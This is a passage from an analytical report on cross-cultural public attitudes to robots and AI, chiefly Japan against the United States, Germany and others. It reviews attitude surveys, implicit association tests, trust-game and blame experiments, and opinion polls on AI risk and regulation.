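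### Surveys published in 2026

The best international evidence on present attitudes is *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026), which compares Germany and Japan. The researchers recruited adults of all ages through a panel company, social media and email. Excluding people who failed attention checks left 176 Germans and 169 Japanese. Everyone saw the same picture of a cleaning robot about a metre tall, read a description of meeting it, and rated whether they would accept autonomous cleaning robots in their city, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

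Both the Germans and the Japanese were favourable, the Germans slightly more so (an average of 5.74 against 5.44). The Japanese reported more fear (2.77 against 2.21) and a greater sense of physical threat (3.27 against 2.52), but they also expected to enjoy the encounter a little more. They had less experience with robots than the Germans, contrary to the idea that Japanese people live surrounded by them.

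The difference in acceptance was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but nationality is a poor guide to how accepting a particular German or Japanese person is. Answers within each country typically lay about 1.39 points from the national average. Dividing the gap of 0.30 between the countries by this spread gives a standardised gap of about 0.22. If the answers in each country roughly follow a bell curve, the two curves overlap by about 91%, and a randomly chosen German would be more accepting than a randomly chosen Japanese person about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Nationality accounts for about 1% of the variation in acceptance. These figures are approximate because people could answer only in whole numbers and many chose high ones.

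A gap this small can be statistically significant because significance also depends on the number of respondents. With 345 people, the standard error (the uncertainty in the estimated gap) was about 0.15 points, and the gap was twice that, just past the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. The same gap would not have been significant with half as many people. It would have been far past the threshold with ten times as many, even though the curves would still have overlapped by 91%.

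The nationalities differed more in the attitudes and feelings associated with acceptance. In the statistical model that Zeng and colleagues fitted, acceptance among the Japanese rose directly with trust and fell with fear, while among the Germans it rose with usefulness and interest and fell with anger. In both countries, people were more accepting if they thought others approved of such robots. Respondents answered at just one point in time, so the causes inferred from the model are only reasonable guesses.

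The evidence that Japanese people are unusually warm towards robots is stronger for care robots. Robotics 24/7's *Care Robot Acceptance Tied to Ethical Perceptions, Report University Researchers* describes a survey of older people and of family and professional caregivers in Japan, Ireland and Finland between November 2018 and February 2019. The Japanese respondents were the most willing to use care robots. According to *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, which reviews such comparisons, the researchers attributed the Japanese result to familiarity with robots and to a care policy that promotes them. They also mentioned culture but did not explain how it mattered.

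Newer evidence on care robots covers only Japan. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* reports that people in Japan are widely open to home-care robots if they can count on privacy, safety and trust. Healthcare in Europe's *Study explores openness for home-care use* reports that about 80% of users were willing to share personal data. Without a foreign comparison, it is unclear whether this share is unusually high.

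### Why the results conflict

Translation, like recruitment, could explain some of the differences between countries. The seventh NARS statement in Japanese means roughly that just hearing the word "robot" makes the respondent want to give up, but the English version says that the word means nothing to the respondent. An anxious person would agree with the Japanese statement and an indifferent person with the English one, even though both answers raise the score for negative attitudes. The Japanese statement about children expresses worry that robots could be a bad influence, while the Spanish version expresses awareness that they could be. According to Bartneck, one person translated the scale and another translated it back into Japanese, so back-translation does not catch every difference in meaning.

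A correctly translated questionnaire may still work differently in another country. When Syrdal and colleagues tried NARS on 28 people at a British university, they dropped three statements that did not fit with the rest, including the one about robots dominating society. They suspected that these statements reflected something particular to Japan, though 28 people are too few to establish that. They found a similar problem with the Frankenstein questionnaire, where Japanese respondents who agreed that humanoids may make us even lazier tended to be more positive about humanoids, while Westerners who agreed tended to be less positive.

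Countries may also differ in how people use a rating scale, whatever the subject. In the German and Japanese survey, 16 of the attitude questions used a scale from 1 to 7, and on 13 of them the Japanese average was nearer to the midpoint of 4. The Japanese appeared both less accepting and more fearful than the Germans, and a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale would produce both results. If the two nationalities felt exactly the same but the Japanese placed every answer a fifth nearer to the midpoint, the German average of 5.74 for acceptance would correspond to a Japanese average of 5.39. The real Japanese average was 5.44, so the habit could explain the entire gap in acceptance. It could not explain all of the gap in physical threat, because the same shift would give a Japanese average of 2.82 and the real one was 3.27. The Japanese respondents probably did find the robot somewhat more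 threatening.

People may also judge themselves against their own neighbours. A Japanese woman who believes that everyone around her loves robots may call herself wary, while a German with the same feelings may call herself relaxed because she thinks the people around her are sceptics. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect. Experts on the cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, but *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, by Heine, Lehman and colleagues, reported that ordinary rating scales failed to show the difference. If the effect applies to robots, survey averages could hide real Japanese warmth towards them. The importance of the effect is uncertain, however, and *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, a later study using two large international surveys, describes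 it as widely discussed but under-examined.

Finally, respondents may be thinking of different machines. The 2014 survey gave no definition or picture of a robot before the NARS questions. A member of an Aibo community presumably thinks of a robot dog, a car worker of a welding arm, and a comics reader of a fictional robot. These differences matter because general attitudes predict reactions to some robots but not others. *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"* found that people with more negative attitudes to interaction liked NAO, a small humanoid, and Petit Qoobo, a cushion with a tail, less than other people did, but found no such relationship for other robots.

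These problems do not all bias the results in the same direction, so correcting for them would not necessarily make the Japanese look warmer. Some studies have found the expected difference; Ikari and colleagues, for example, measured greater moral care for robots among the Japanese. But a large and general Japanese fondness for robots should have appeared in most of these comparisons despite their flaws, and it did not.

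### Questions about machines that act alone

Two surveys let people say in their own words what robots should not do, and so came closer to measuring attitudes to autonomy than the rating scales did. *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome* (Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues, 2011) reports the one that supports the view that Japanese people are at ease with robots. This survey, which led to the Frankenstein questionnaire, asked 130 people in Britain and 205 in Japan how they felt about humanoids becoming widespread and which activities humanoids should and should not perform. Most of the Japanese respondents were students. The British respondents were recruited through past participants in robot experiments, who passed the questions on to others.

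Japanese respondents were less enthusiastic about humanoids than British respondents, but also less inclined to keep them out of human work. Only 29% of the Japanese expressed nothing negative about humanoids becoming widespread, compared with 52% of the British. Among people who named activities that should be forbidden to humanoids, 41% of the Japanese named ones that need human qualities, a category that included decision making, compared with 71% of the British. The other Japanese answers were mostly about activities such as crime and war. If these answers are a fair guide, the Japanese minded humanoids' independence less even though they liked humanoids less. That would support the claim about autonomy, and it would mean that acceptance can't be inferred from liking, as it usually is.

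The researchers counted decision making together with caring, emotional support, education and medicine. A British respondent who thought robots make cold nurses went into the same category as one who thought robots should never decide anything, so the totals don't show how much of the gap concerned decisions.

The second survey, Nomura's *General Republics' Opinions on Robot Ethics*, contrasts with the first. It asked 100 people in each of four countries in early 2013 what ethical problems robots would cause and how to solve them. In Japan 52% proposed restrictions, such as limiting where people may use robots or not giving robots the ability to think, compared with 43% in both the United States and Germany, and 30% in France. Nomura concluded that the Japanese tended to favour restricting robots.

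Most of the Japanese lead over the Americans and Germans in support for restrictions arises because many more people in those two countries named no problem, and so had nothing to solve. Only 6% of the Japanese named none, compared with 26% of the Americans, 27% of the Germans and 21% of the French. Among those who did name a problem, 55% of the Japanese, 58% of the Americans, 59% of the Germans and 38% of the French favored restrictions. The Japanese were more likely to name a problem, and those who did were about as likely as their American and German counterparts to favor restricting robots. These answers do not fit the idea that the Japanese public is at ease with independent machines, although people can want limits on where robots may go without wanting robots supervised. Only 13% of the Japanese mentioned unemployment, the lowest share of the four countries, which fits the explanation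 from job security better than it fits a general lack of worry.

There is slight evidence that NARS scores are connected with how people react to a robot's independence. The 28 British participants whom Syrdal and colleagues tested also spent time with two versions of a real robot. One drove straight to its goal, while the other slowed down near people, followed them with its camera and waited for them. Participants with more negative attitudes to interaction tended to rate the second version as more autonomous and less predictable, and they felt less comfortable with it. To adapt to people, a robot has to sense its surroundings and make choices, which may be what wary participants disliked. But the researchers calculated 128 correlations between attitudes and the traits that people saw in the robots. They found 15 that were significant, and about six would be expected by chance, so any single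 one may be a chance result.

Zeng and colleagues used the word "autonomous" in their question, and the Japanese average was well above the midpoint. However, all respondents were judging the same machine, which cleans floors at less than walking pace, so the results cannot show whether they accepted its autonomy or simply liked clean streets.

A questionnaire could measure how much people mind a robot acting without an operator's approval by showing half of the respondents in each country a delivery robot whose operator approves every road crossing, and the other half an identical robot that crosses by itself. Comparing the drop in acceptance between the two versions in Japan and Germany would be much more reliable than comparing average scores, since a translation error or a habit of agreeing would affect both versions alike. A habit of choosing answers near the midpoint would still shrink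 the Japanese drop somewhat, so a slightly smaller drop in Japan would be weak evidence that people there mind less. None of the comparisons described here used this design.

Even that design would measure only what people expect to accept. Most respondents have never encountered a robot that crosses roads alone, and their answers could change once one blocks a wheelchair or frightens a child. People may also come to tolerate a machine they objected to in a questionnaire, particularly if it does a job that nobody is available to do.

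## Experiments on trust, blame and cooperation with machines

People may answer questionnaires about robots the way they think they should, or may not know how they would treat a machine until they meet one. Psychologists have therefore measured reactions that are hard to control, and have set up games in which players must give up money to treat a machine decently. In these experiments, Japanese participants treated machines more like people than American participants did, but there is much less evidence that they were more willing to let machines make decisions. The data comparing countries all date from before 2025, so they do not show how people feel about today's AI.

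### The implicit association test

The implicit association test infers attitudes from how fast people sort words and pictures. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Attitudes Toward Robots* (Vasudevan, 2008) explained it with an example from the test's inventors. Participants used only two keys to sort flower names, insect names, pleasant words and unpleasant words. They were faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words than when insects did, presumably because most people already connect flowers with pleasant things.

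A version about robots has five steps:

1. The participant sorts pictures, pressing E for a robot and I for a human.
2. The participant sorts words, pressing E for a pleasant word and I for an unpleasant one.
3. Pictures and words appear in a mixed order. E now means "robot or pleasant word" and I means "human or unpleasant word".
4. The participant sorts only pictures again, but with the keys swapped, so that E means human and I means robot.
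5. Pictures and words appear in a mixed order again. E now means "human or pleasant word" and I means "robot or unpleasant word".

Psychologists calculate the score, called D, from the mixed steps only. They subtract the participant's average response time in one mixed step from the average in the other, then divide by the standard deviation of the response times in both steps combined. Suppose someone averages 800 milliseconds when robots share a key with pleasant words and 700 when humans do, with a standard deviation of 400. D is then (800 − 700) / 400 = 0.25. The score can range from −2 to 2. By the usual convention, a score between −0.15 and 0.15 means no preference, about 0.35 is moderate and about 0.65 is strong, so this person slightly prefers humans.

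Vasudevan's thesis reports the same data as the study of Japanese "robot mania" by MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho. The researchers emailed a random sample of academic staff at Indiana University and Osaka University. In total, 479 people in the United States and 237 in Japan took part. Only 11 of the Japanese participants were women, so the fairest comparison is between the men.

| Measure (men only) | Japan | United States |
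|---|---|---|
| Stated preference, from −3 (people) to +3 (robots) | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Stated warmth towards robots, from −5 to +5 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Implicit preference for humans over robots (D) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Implicit association of robots with weapons (D) | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The Japanese men gave slightly more favourable answers about robots than the American men, by about 0.39 of the whole sample's standard deviation for preference and 0.28 for warmth. The difference disappeared in a test in which they sorted robots and humans with pleasant and unpleasant words. A second version of the test replaced the words with silhouettes of weapons and harmless objects, and the Americans connected robots with weapons slightly more strongly than the Japanese did, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Yet the American men also said more firmly than the Japanese that people are more threatening than robots.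 Vasudevan suggested that the higher rate of violent crime in the United States might be the reason.

*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* repeated the exercise with 158 Dutch and 162 Japanese participants, in two experiments that used photographs of real robots. Nationality accounted for only about 2% of the variation in NARS scores in each experiment. The Dutch were more negative about robots and emotions in one experiment, and about interacting with robots in the other. On the implicit test, the Dutch favoured humans more strongly in the first experiment (0.33 against 0.19), but the difference was not significant after adjustment for age and education. In the second experiment, the Japanese favoured humans slightly more (0.29 against 0.25). Many more Japanese than Dutch recruits dropped out (210 against 60), which makes the comparison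 less reliable.

One explanation for the mismatch is that Japanese people say what they think people in a robot-friendly nation should say. Vasudevan gave the example of someone who shares that national self-image but feels uneasy when a robot turns their grandmother over in her hospital bed. This can't be the only cause, because the university study found that stated and implicit preferences were unrelated among American professors too (the correlation was 0.05 in the United States and −0.05 in Japan). The Dutch and Japanese results seem to fit the explanation better. Dutch people with more negative stated attitudes also showed a stronger implicit preference for humans, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31, while there was no relation among the Japanese.

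The implicit score may not be the more accurate one. Vasudevan described research in which heavy drinkers showed negative associations with alcohol on the standard test, probably because they had picked up society's disapproval of drinking. A version based on each person's own likes and dislikes found positive associations. The test also compares robots with humans, so someone who is cold towards people can appear to like robots. It doesn't specify what a robot does or who controls it, so it cannot measure attitudes to autonomy.

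### Comfort with humanlike robots

A larger national difference appears when researchers vary how human a robot seems. Castelo and Sarvary (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, ran three online studies in which Americans and Japanese saw a picture of a robot and rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel interacting with it. The researchers reversed these ratings to get a comfort score from 0 to 10.

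The second study, with 200 Americans and 193 Japanese, used a photograph of the roboticist who designed the android Nadine in her own likeness. Some participants saw the photograph labelled "human", while others saw it labelled as a robot.

| What participants saw | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| The roboticist, presented as a human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| Kuri, a robot with little resemblance to a human | 6.77 | 6.97 |
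| The roboticist, presented as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Nadine, the android | 3.34 | 5.19 |

Changing only the label on the photograph lowered comfort by 3.74 points among Americans and by about half as much, 1.74 points, among the Japanese. The drop must therefore have come from the idea of a machine that could pass for a person.

In the first study, Americans were more comfortable than the Japanese with two robots that did not look very human, Kuri (7.20 against 6.22) and Jibo (7.24 against 6.15), so the Japanese were not more comfortable with robots in general. Their tolerance of the android Nadine is weak evidence of how people would receive the machines that companies want to put in warehouses and on pavements, because most of those look less human than Nadine does.

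The third study varied the robot's described emotional ability rather than its appearance. All participants saw Pepper, a customer-service robot, but only some read that it could understand and express emotions. This description lowered comfort among Americans from 6.78 to 5.86 and raised it among the Japanese from 5.02 to 5.64. A tendency to choose middling answers could not explain these opposite effects, so the result is more informative than most comparisons of average ratings, although the Japanese increase was only borderline statistically significant. The Japanese were also much more willing to say that robots have something of a soul (2.93 against 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 10).

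These results don't show how much people want a machine to do by itself, because Castelo and Sarvary described Pepper's emotional abilities but not what it was allowed to do without approval. A robot that recognises that a customer is upset may still have to call a manager before giving a refund.

### Playing a game with an AI

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) gave people a financial reason to treat a machine badly. They recruited 600 people in Japan in the summer of 2021 and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study that used the same instructions. Each participant played one game once, against either another person or an AI. The instructions said that developers were making the AI sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as humans are.

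In the trust game, the first player can either stop, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. In Japan each point was worth ¥2, so a second player whom the AI had trusted could share fairly and earn ¥140, or exploit the AI and earn ¥200.

A purely selfish second player always takes the ¥200. A first player who expects this stops, and both get ¥60 when they could have had ¥140 each. Trusting earns the first player more on average only if the second player shares more than 43% of the time, because 43% of ¥140 is about the ¥60 the first player gets by stopping.

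The table shows how often second players exploited a partner who had trusted them.

| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 34% | 44% |
| United States | 25% | 66% |

Americans were more than twice as likely to exploit the AI as to exploit a person. An AI that trusted every partner would average 39 points with the Japanese players (0.56 × 70), more than the 30 it would get by not trusting them. With the Americans it would average only 24 (0.34 × 70), so it would do better never to trust them.

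In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Japanese participants cooperated with the AI and with humans at almost the same rate (42% and 41%), while Americans cooperated less with the AI (36%) than with humans (49%).

Karpus and colleagues overstated their findings when they wrote in their abstract that the exploitation of AI is absent in Japan. In the trust game, Japanese players exploited the AI ten percentage points more often than they exploited humans, although the researchers could not rule out chance. They calculated that their study had only a 23% probability of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed across the two games.

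Better evidence supports the claim that Japanese people exploit AI less than Americans do. In the trust game, the odds of cooperating with the AI, relative to the odds of cooperating with a human, were about 3.9 times as high in Japan as in the United States. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 10.6, so the size of the difference is very uncertain but its direction is fairly clear. In the prisoner's dilemma, among players who expected their partner to cooperate, the same ratio was 1.8, but the interval ran from 0.5 to 5.9, so the result is compatible with no difference between the countries.

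After the game, participants rated their emotions from 0 to 6. Japanese players who had exploited the AI reported an average guilt of 2.5, compared with 0.7 among Americans. Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a human (1.5), while Japanese players felt about equally guilty whether they had exploited a human or the AI. Guilt may explain why Japanese players exploited the AI less, but the researchers warned that they had found only a correlation. Japanese players might also worry more about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or might imagine a person who would benefit from the AI's success.

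In this experiment, Japanese participants were kinder than Americans to an AI that depended on them, and the guilt fits the greater moral care for robots that Ikari and colleagues found in Japan. But the first players' choices suggest that the Japanese did not trust the AI more. As first players, 79% of Japanese and 78% of Americans trusted it, which meant leaving both players' earnings to its choice, with nobody to check or overrule it. Across both games, 57% of Japanese and 63% of Americans predicted that the AI would cooperate, a difference that could be due to chance.

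### Blaming a robot for its choice

*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) comes closer to the question of autonomy, because the robot in its experiments makes a life-and-death decision by itself. In the main experiment, participants read about a runaway train in a mine with four miners aboard. Opening a chute would save them by dropping a load of coal on the track, but it would also drop a fifth miner to his death. In some versions a human worker makes the decision, and in others an advanced robot does. Participants first said whether opening the chute was morally permissible. They then learned the decision and said how much blame the worker or robot deserved.

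The analysis covered 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans from an online marketplace. The table shows the share who thought opening the chute was permissible.

| | Human decides | Robot decides |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 39.7% | 50.6% |
| United States | 56.8% | 54.8% |

Japanese participants were more accepting of a robot sacrificing somebody than of a person doing so, but American participants were not. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted this from the idea that people in Japan tend to keep the same relationships for life, which makes it harder to accept a person sacrificing somebody. A robot has no such relationships, so this reason doesn't apply to it.

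This is weak evidence that the Japanese are at ease with a robot's independent decision. They were stricter than Americans towards the human, but no more permissive towards the robot. The difference between the countries only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). It also did not appear when the researchers compared a similar American study with an earlier experiment on 503 Japanese adults, in which the robot or worker could switch the train to a side track. In that comparison, people in both countries were somewhat more permissive towards the robot.

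Participants were also asked about the act, not about who should have the power to decide. They could think that opening the chute is right and still want a person at the controls. The human in the story replaces the robot rather than supervising it, so the responses don't show whether participants wanted human supervision.

Blame followed the same pattern in both countries. When the chute opened, participants blamed the robot and the human about equally. When the robot or human did nothing and the four miners died, they blamed the robot more (an average of 23.7 against 14.3 for the human, where zero meant no blame). The gap was about 0.36 standard deviations overall, with 0.42 in Japan and 0.24 in the United States, where it was not significant by itself. Komatsu and colleagues suggested that people sympathise with a human who cannot bring himself to kill one person to save four, and find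 it harder to imagine why a robot would hesitate. If so, Japanese people sympathise with robots in this position no more than Americans do.

When explaining their blame ratings, 16.7% of the Japanese participants and 23.8% of the Americans refused to treat the robot as something that can be blamed, writing that it was only a machine or that its designers were responsible. The Japanese also rated the robot as more trustworthy (6.52 against 5.95 on a scale from 1 to 10), the opposite of what the trust game would suggest. But the Japanese participants averaged 21 years old and the Americans 37, so age could explain the difference in stated trust as easily as nationality could.

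People who readily blame a robot might be less inclined to hold humans accountable for it. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham used stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions, and found that the more participants blamed one party, human or machine, the less they blamed the other. If that holds in Japan, people who blame a delivery robot for knocking somebody over may blame the company that deployed it a little less. But Meier and colleagues also found that people blamed humans and machines equally for breaking the same rule. This need not contradict the mine experiments, since people are unusually willing to forgive a human for failing to sacrifice someone, and may be less sympathetic to ordinary negligence.

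### From online games to real machines

None of these experiments varied how much the machine decided by itself, or compared a machine acting alone with one under a supervisor. Researchers could easily adapt the trust game to do so by letting the first player give up, say, five points to have a person review the AI's choice. If Japanese players chose the review less often than Americans did, that would be good evidence that they are more at ease with autonomous machines, and it would not depend on how people in each country use a rating scale.

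It is hard to generalise from the games to real machines. Players in the trust game met the AI once, anonymously, and could gain well under a dollar by exploiting it. Nobody received the AI's points, whereas a delivery robot belongs to somebody. Karpus and colleagues cited research showing that people share more with a computer when its earnings go to a human. Americans may therefore treat a local shop's robot better than they treated the AI, which would make the gap between the countries smaller than it was in the game.

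Karpus and colleagues give the example of two drivers meeting at a narrow gap beside a broken-down truck. If both slow down, both get through. A driver who is confident that the other will yield can push ahead, and an automated taxi that always yields would give drivers that confidence. Karpus and colleagues expect automated taxis to catch on in Tokyo before New York if their results hold on real roads. However, drivers who push in front of a car risk injury, unlike participants choosing a star on a screen, and that risk may restrain American drivers more than guilt does. The prediction also concerns how other drivers would treat the taxi, not whether passengers would get into one without a driver.

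Consideration for machines could still make autonomy easier. Suppose a pavement robot stops whenever somebody steps in front of it. The less often people block it for fun, the less often a remote operator has to rescue it, so one operator can look after more robots and each robot spends more of its time acting alone. Japan could then have more autonomous robots even if its people trusted a machine's judgement no more than Americans do. Researchers could check this by running the same robot in Tokyo and New York and counting how often people deliberately get in its way.

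## Opinion polls on AI risk and regulation

Most of the questionnaires and experiments comparing countries relied on students, volunteers or a few hundred panel members. Opinion polls usually use larger samples chosen to resemble the whole adult population, so they are better evidence of what the Japanese public thinks. However, nearly all the recent polls are about AI software rather than robots. Japanese respondents are less concerned about AI than Americans, about as concerned as Germans, and doubtful that their government can regulate it well.

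### Excited, anxious or neither

The newest international poll, the 2026 edition of the market research company Ipsos's annual AI Monitor, covered 32 countries. According to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026), 47% of Japanese respondents were excited about products and services that use AI, and 31% were anxious about them. Half thought that such products have more benefits than drawbacks. 64% expected AI to change their lives significantly in the next three to five years, close to the 32-country average of 66%.

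The translation probably did not make the Japanese look calmer than they are. For the English statement that AI products "make me nervous", the Japanese release uses *fuan*, an everyday word for worry or unease that is broader than "nervous". For "excited", it uses *wakuwaku*, which suggests a child's anticipation before a trip.

Ipsos measures excitement and anxiety with separate statements, so a person can agree with both or with neither. At least 22% of Japanese respondents agreed with neither (100 − 47 − 31), and the share is larger if anyone agreed with both. Some of the calm may therefore be a lack of strong feeling. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, charted agreement with eight statements from the 2025 Ipsos edition, including the ones about excitement and nervousness, and Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement. Few Japanese respondents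 may say they are nervous partly because they are less likely to agree with survey statements in general.

*1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports on a Japanese interview survey that began on 12 June. Interviewers approached 2,000 adults, and 57.1% (about 1,140 people) gave valid responses. Of these, 24.9% believed that more advanced AI would replace their friends and families, and 65.1% did not. The share who believed this was between 29% and 33% in every age group under 60, so it must have been lower among people aged 60 and over.

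This is a prediction, so people who welcome the prospect and people who dread it could both answer yes. An Ipsos survey for Google in autumn 2025 asked more directly how people felt about using AI for companionship. Very few Japanese respondents were extremely excited, and 18% answered "don't know", the highest share in 21 countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Americans and Canadians were the most likely to say they were not excited at all.

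### Two readings of one survey

Mikitani cited the low share of anxious Japanese respondents in a 32-country Ipsos survey as evidence of Japanese optimism. Two months after his column, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an article that also used Ipsos data but described Japan's public as "strikingly pessimistic". Both writers very probably used the 2024 survey, since the 2025 edition covered only 30 countries. The 2024 survey questioned more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, including about 1,000 in Japan.

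Both writers may have read the survey correctly. Mikitani cited a statement about fear, while the Sasakawa article relied mainly on statements about benefits, such as whether AI will improve the economy or the respondent's job. A shopkeeper who has never used a chatbot and rarely thinks about AI might disagree both that it makes her nervous and that it will improve her work. Her first answer would count as evidence that Japanese people are calm about AI, and her second as evidence that they are pessimistic about it, although she is indifferent.

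The two accounts also compare Japan with different countries. The Sasakawa article contrasts Japan with China and other Asian countries, where people expect much more from AI, though it acknowledges that Japanese answers resemble those in several Western countries. People who call Japan relaxed are usually comparing it with the United States. Because Japanese opinion falls between Chinese and American opinion, it can look pessimistic compared with China and optimistic compared with the United States.

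Almost half of the Japanese respondents in 2026 were excited, so indifference can't explain everything. Many people may have mixed feelings, as the Frankenstein questionnaire suggested they do about humanoid robots.

### The same question in seven countries

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which asked adults in 25 countries how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel". Pew avoided the problem of agreement by making respondents choose between more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, and equally both. It also asked how much they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The table gives percentages for Japan and six other countries, leaving out people who were unsure or did not answer.

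| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Trust own country to regulate AI | Little or no trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 41 | 39 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 55 | 29 |
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 44 | 47 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 70 | 20 |
| France | 35 | 49 | 15 | 47 | 45 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 57 | 30 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 37 | 48 |

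The Japanese were far less concerned about AI than Americans, about as concerned as Germans, and more concerned than South Koreans. If Japan's 28% shows that a country is at ease with AI, then Germany is also at ease with it, without the cultural influence of Shinto or *Astro Boy*. These results are hard to reconcile with any explanation that depends on something unique to Japan. They fit better with the United States, Italy and a few other countries being unusually worried.

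Pew interviewed people by telephone in Japan, South Korea and the European countries in the table between January and April 2025. Most American respondents answered online, and the American figures in the two columns on trust come from a different sample than those in the three columns on feelings. People may be more willing to admit worry online than to an interviewer, but the effect would have to be very large to produce the 22-point gap between Japan and the United States.

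Older people in Japan were much more likely to be concerned about AI. Among those aged 50 and over, 38% were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of those aged 35 to 49 and 14% of those under 35. In the United States, the shares were 54%, 48% and 47%. The difference between the countries is 33 points in the youngest group and 16 in the oldest. Japanese people who were alive when *Astro Boy* first appeared are in the most concerned age group, but older people were also more concerned in most of the other countries.

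The Japanese figures are more than a year and a half old, and AI has become much more capable since they were collected. When Pew repeated the question in the United States in June 2026, 52% of respondents were mainly concerned, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were mainly excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). American opinion had hardly changed in a year, but it is unknown whether Japanese opinion was as stable.

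Japan ranked fifth from the bottom of the 25 countries in how much people trusted their own country to regulate AI. Only 7% of Japanese respondents had a lot of trust, 34% had some, and 21% were not sure. About as many trusted the United States (41%) and the European Union (43%) as trusted Japan, but only 7% trusted China. Fewer distrusted the EU (21%) or the United States (32%) than distrusted Japan (39%), because more had no opinion about foreign regulators.

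Ipsos found even less trust in its 2025 survey. Stanford HAI reported that only 32% of Japanese respondents trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, one point above the United States, which came last among the 30 countries. The share was 46% in South Korea and 49% in Germany. The Japanese figure may be low partly because Japanese respondents agree less with survey statements in general, but Pew also found Japan near the bottom without asking people to agree with a statement.

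### Support for regulation

In an April 2023 telephone poll by the news agency Kyodo, 69.4% of respondents called for stricter regulation of AI development (The Japan Times, 2023). This is the most direct evidence against the idea that the Japanese are so comfortable with AI that they want light regulation. However, the poll is three and a half years old and was taken when chatbots were spreading quickly. The Sasakawa article, published in March 2026, still cites it in the present tense as the view of about 70% of the population.

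The closest more recent poll covers only one danger, misinformation made with generative AI. The Japan News' *89% seek regulation of AI-generated misinformation in Japan* (2024) reports that in a nationwide postal survey by the Yomiuri newspaper in March and April 2024, 89% of respondents thought the law should regulate such misinformation, and 86% feared it could manipulate public opinion. Respondents also saw advantages in the technology, with 53% hoping for more efficient work and 45% for help with labour shortages. The 89% figure does not show support for regulating AI in general, because people can want fake videos banned without wanting office software regulated.

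A question from the Ipsos survey for Google appears to show the opposite. Asked which was more important, 67% of Japanese respondents chose advances in science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, and 33% chose protecting affected industries through regulation. The share choosing innovation was 70% in South Korea, 65% in France, 63% in Germany, 54% in the United Kingdom and 53% in the United States. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults each in Japan and most of the other countries, online, between 22 September and 10 October 2025.

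The question sets new medicines against the protection of existing industries, a wording that favors light regulation. Someone who thinks developers should have to prove their models safe has no way to say so, and may well choose the medicines. The answers show that most Japanese people would not restrict AI to shield businesses from competition. This is compatible with the 69.4% who had wanted stricter regulation of development, because a person can want both new medicines and safety rules.

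The French result also shows that answers to such a question explain little about policy. French respondents were almost as keen on innovation as the Japanese, yet France is subject to the European Union's AI Act, which imposes detailed obligations on providers.

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including Japan, found that 70% think AI needs regulation, The New Times reported. Support for regulation is common among publics that also use AI and expect benefits from it, as 66% of respondents used AI regularly and 83% expected a wide range of benefits. These global averages don't establish what people in Japan think.

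### Three proposed causes of pessimism

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation suggested three reasons for Japan's pessimism about AI: a bleak economic outlook, low trust in authorities, and low use of AI combined with worries about using it. Each reason implies that certain people should be more pessimistic than others, which can be roughly checked against the polls.

#### The economic outlook

People who expect hard times may see AI as a threat to their jobs rather than as a way to earn more. The Sasakawa article cites research in which younger workers and those on non-standard contracts were more afraid of losing their jobs to AI. According to The Japan Times (2018), a Pew survey that year had already found that the Japanese public feared job losses and greater inequality from robots and AI, despite the government's optimistic plans.

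More recent polls suggest that fear for jobs is not the main source of Japanese pessimism about AI. Stanford HAI reported that in 2025 more than 60% of Japanese respondents said AI was more likely to create jobs than eliminate them, while 67% of Americans expected it to eliminate jobs and disrupt industries. (The chart beside this finding covers a different question, so the exact Japanese figure is missing.) Young adults, who have the longest careers ahead of them, were also the least concerned about AI in Pew's survey. Although they may worry about their jobs and still like other things about AI, that would not explain why concern is concentrated among people over 50, many of whom have retired or soon will.

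The labour shortage could explain why the economy has less effect than the Sasakawa article predicts. Because employers are short of staff, a worker can be pessimistic about Japan's growth but still confident of finding another job.

#### Trust in authorities

The Sasakawa article argues that people who distrust the government and large companies will also distrust the technology both promote. Pew's results support this within Japan. Of the Japanese who were mainly excited about AI, 52% trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 42% of those equally excited and concerned and 32% of those mainly concerned.

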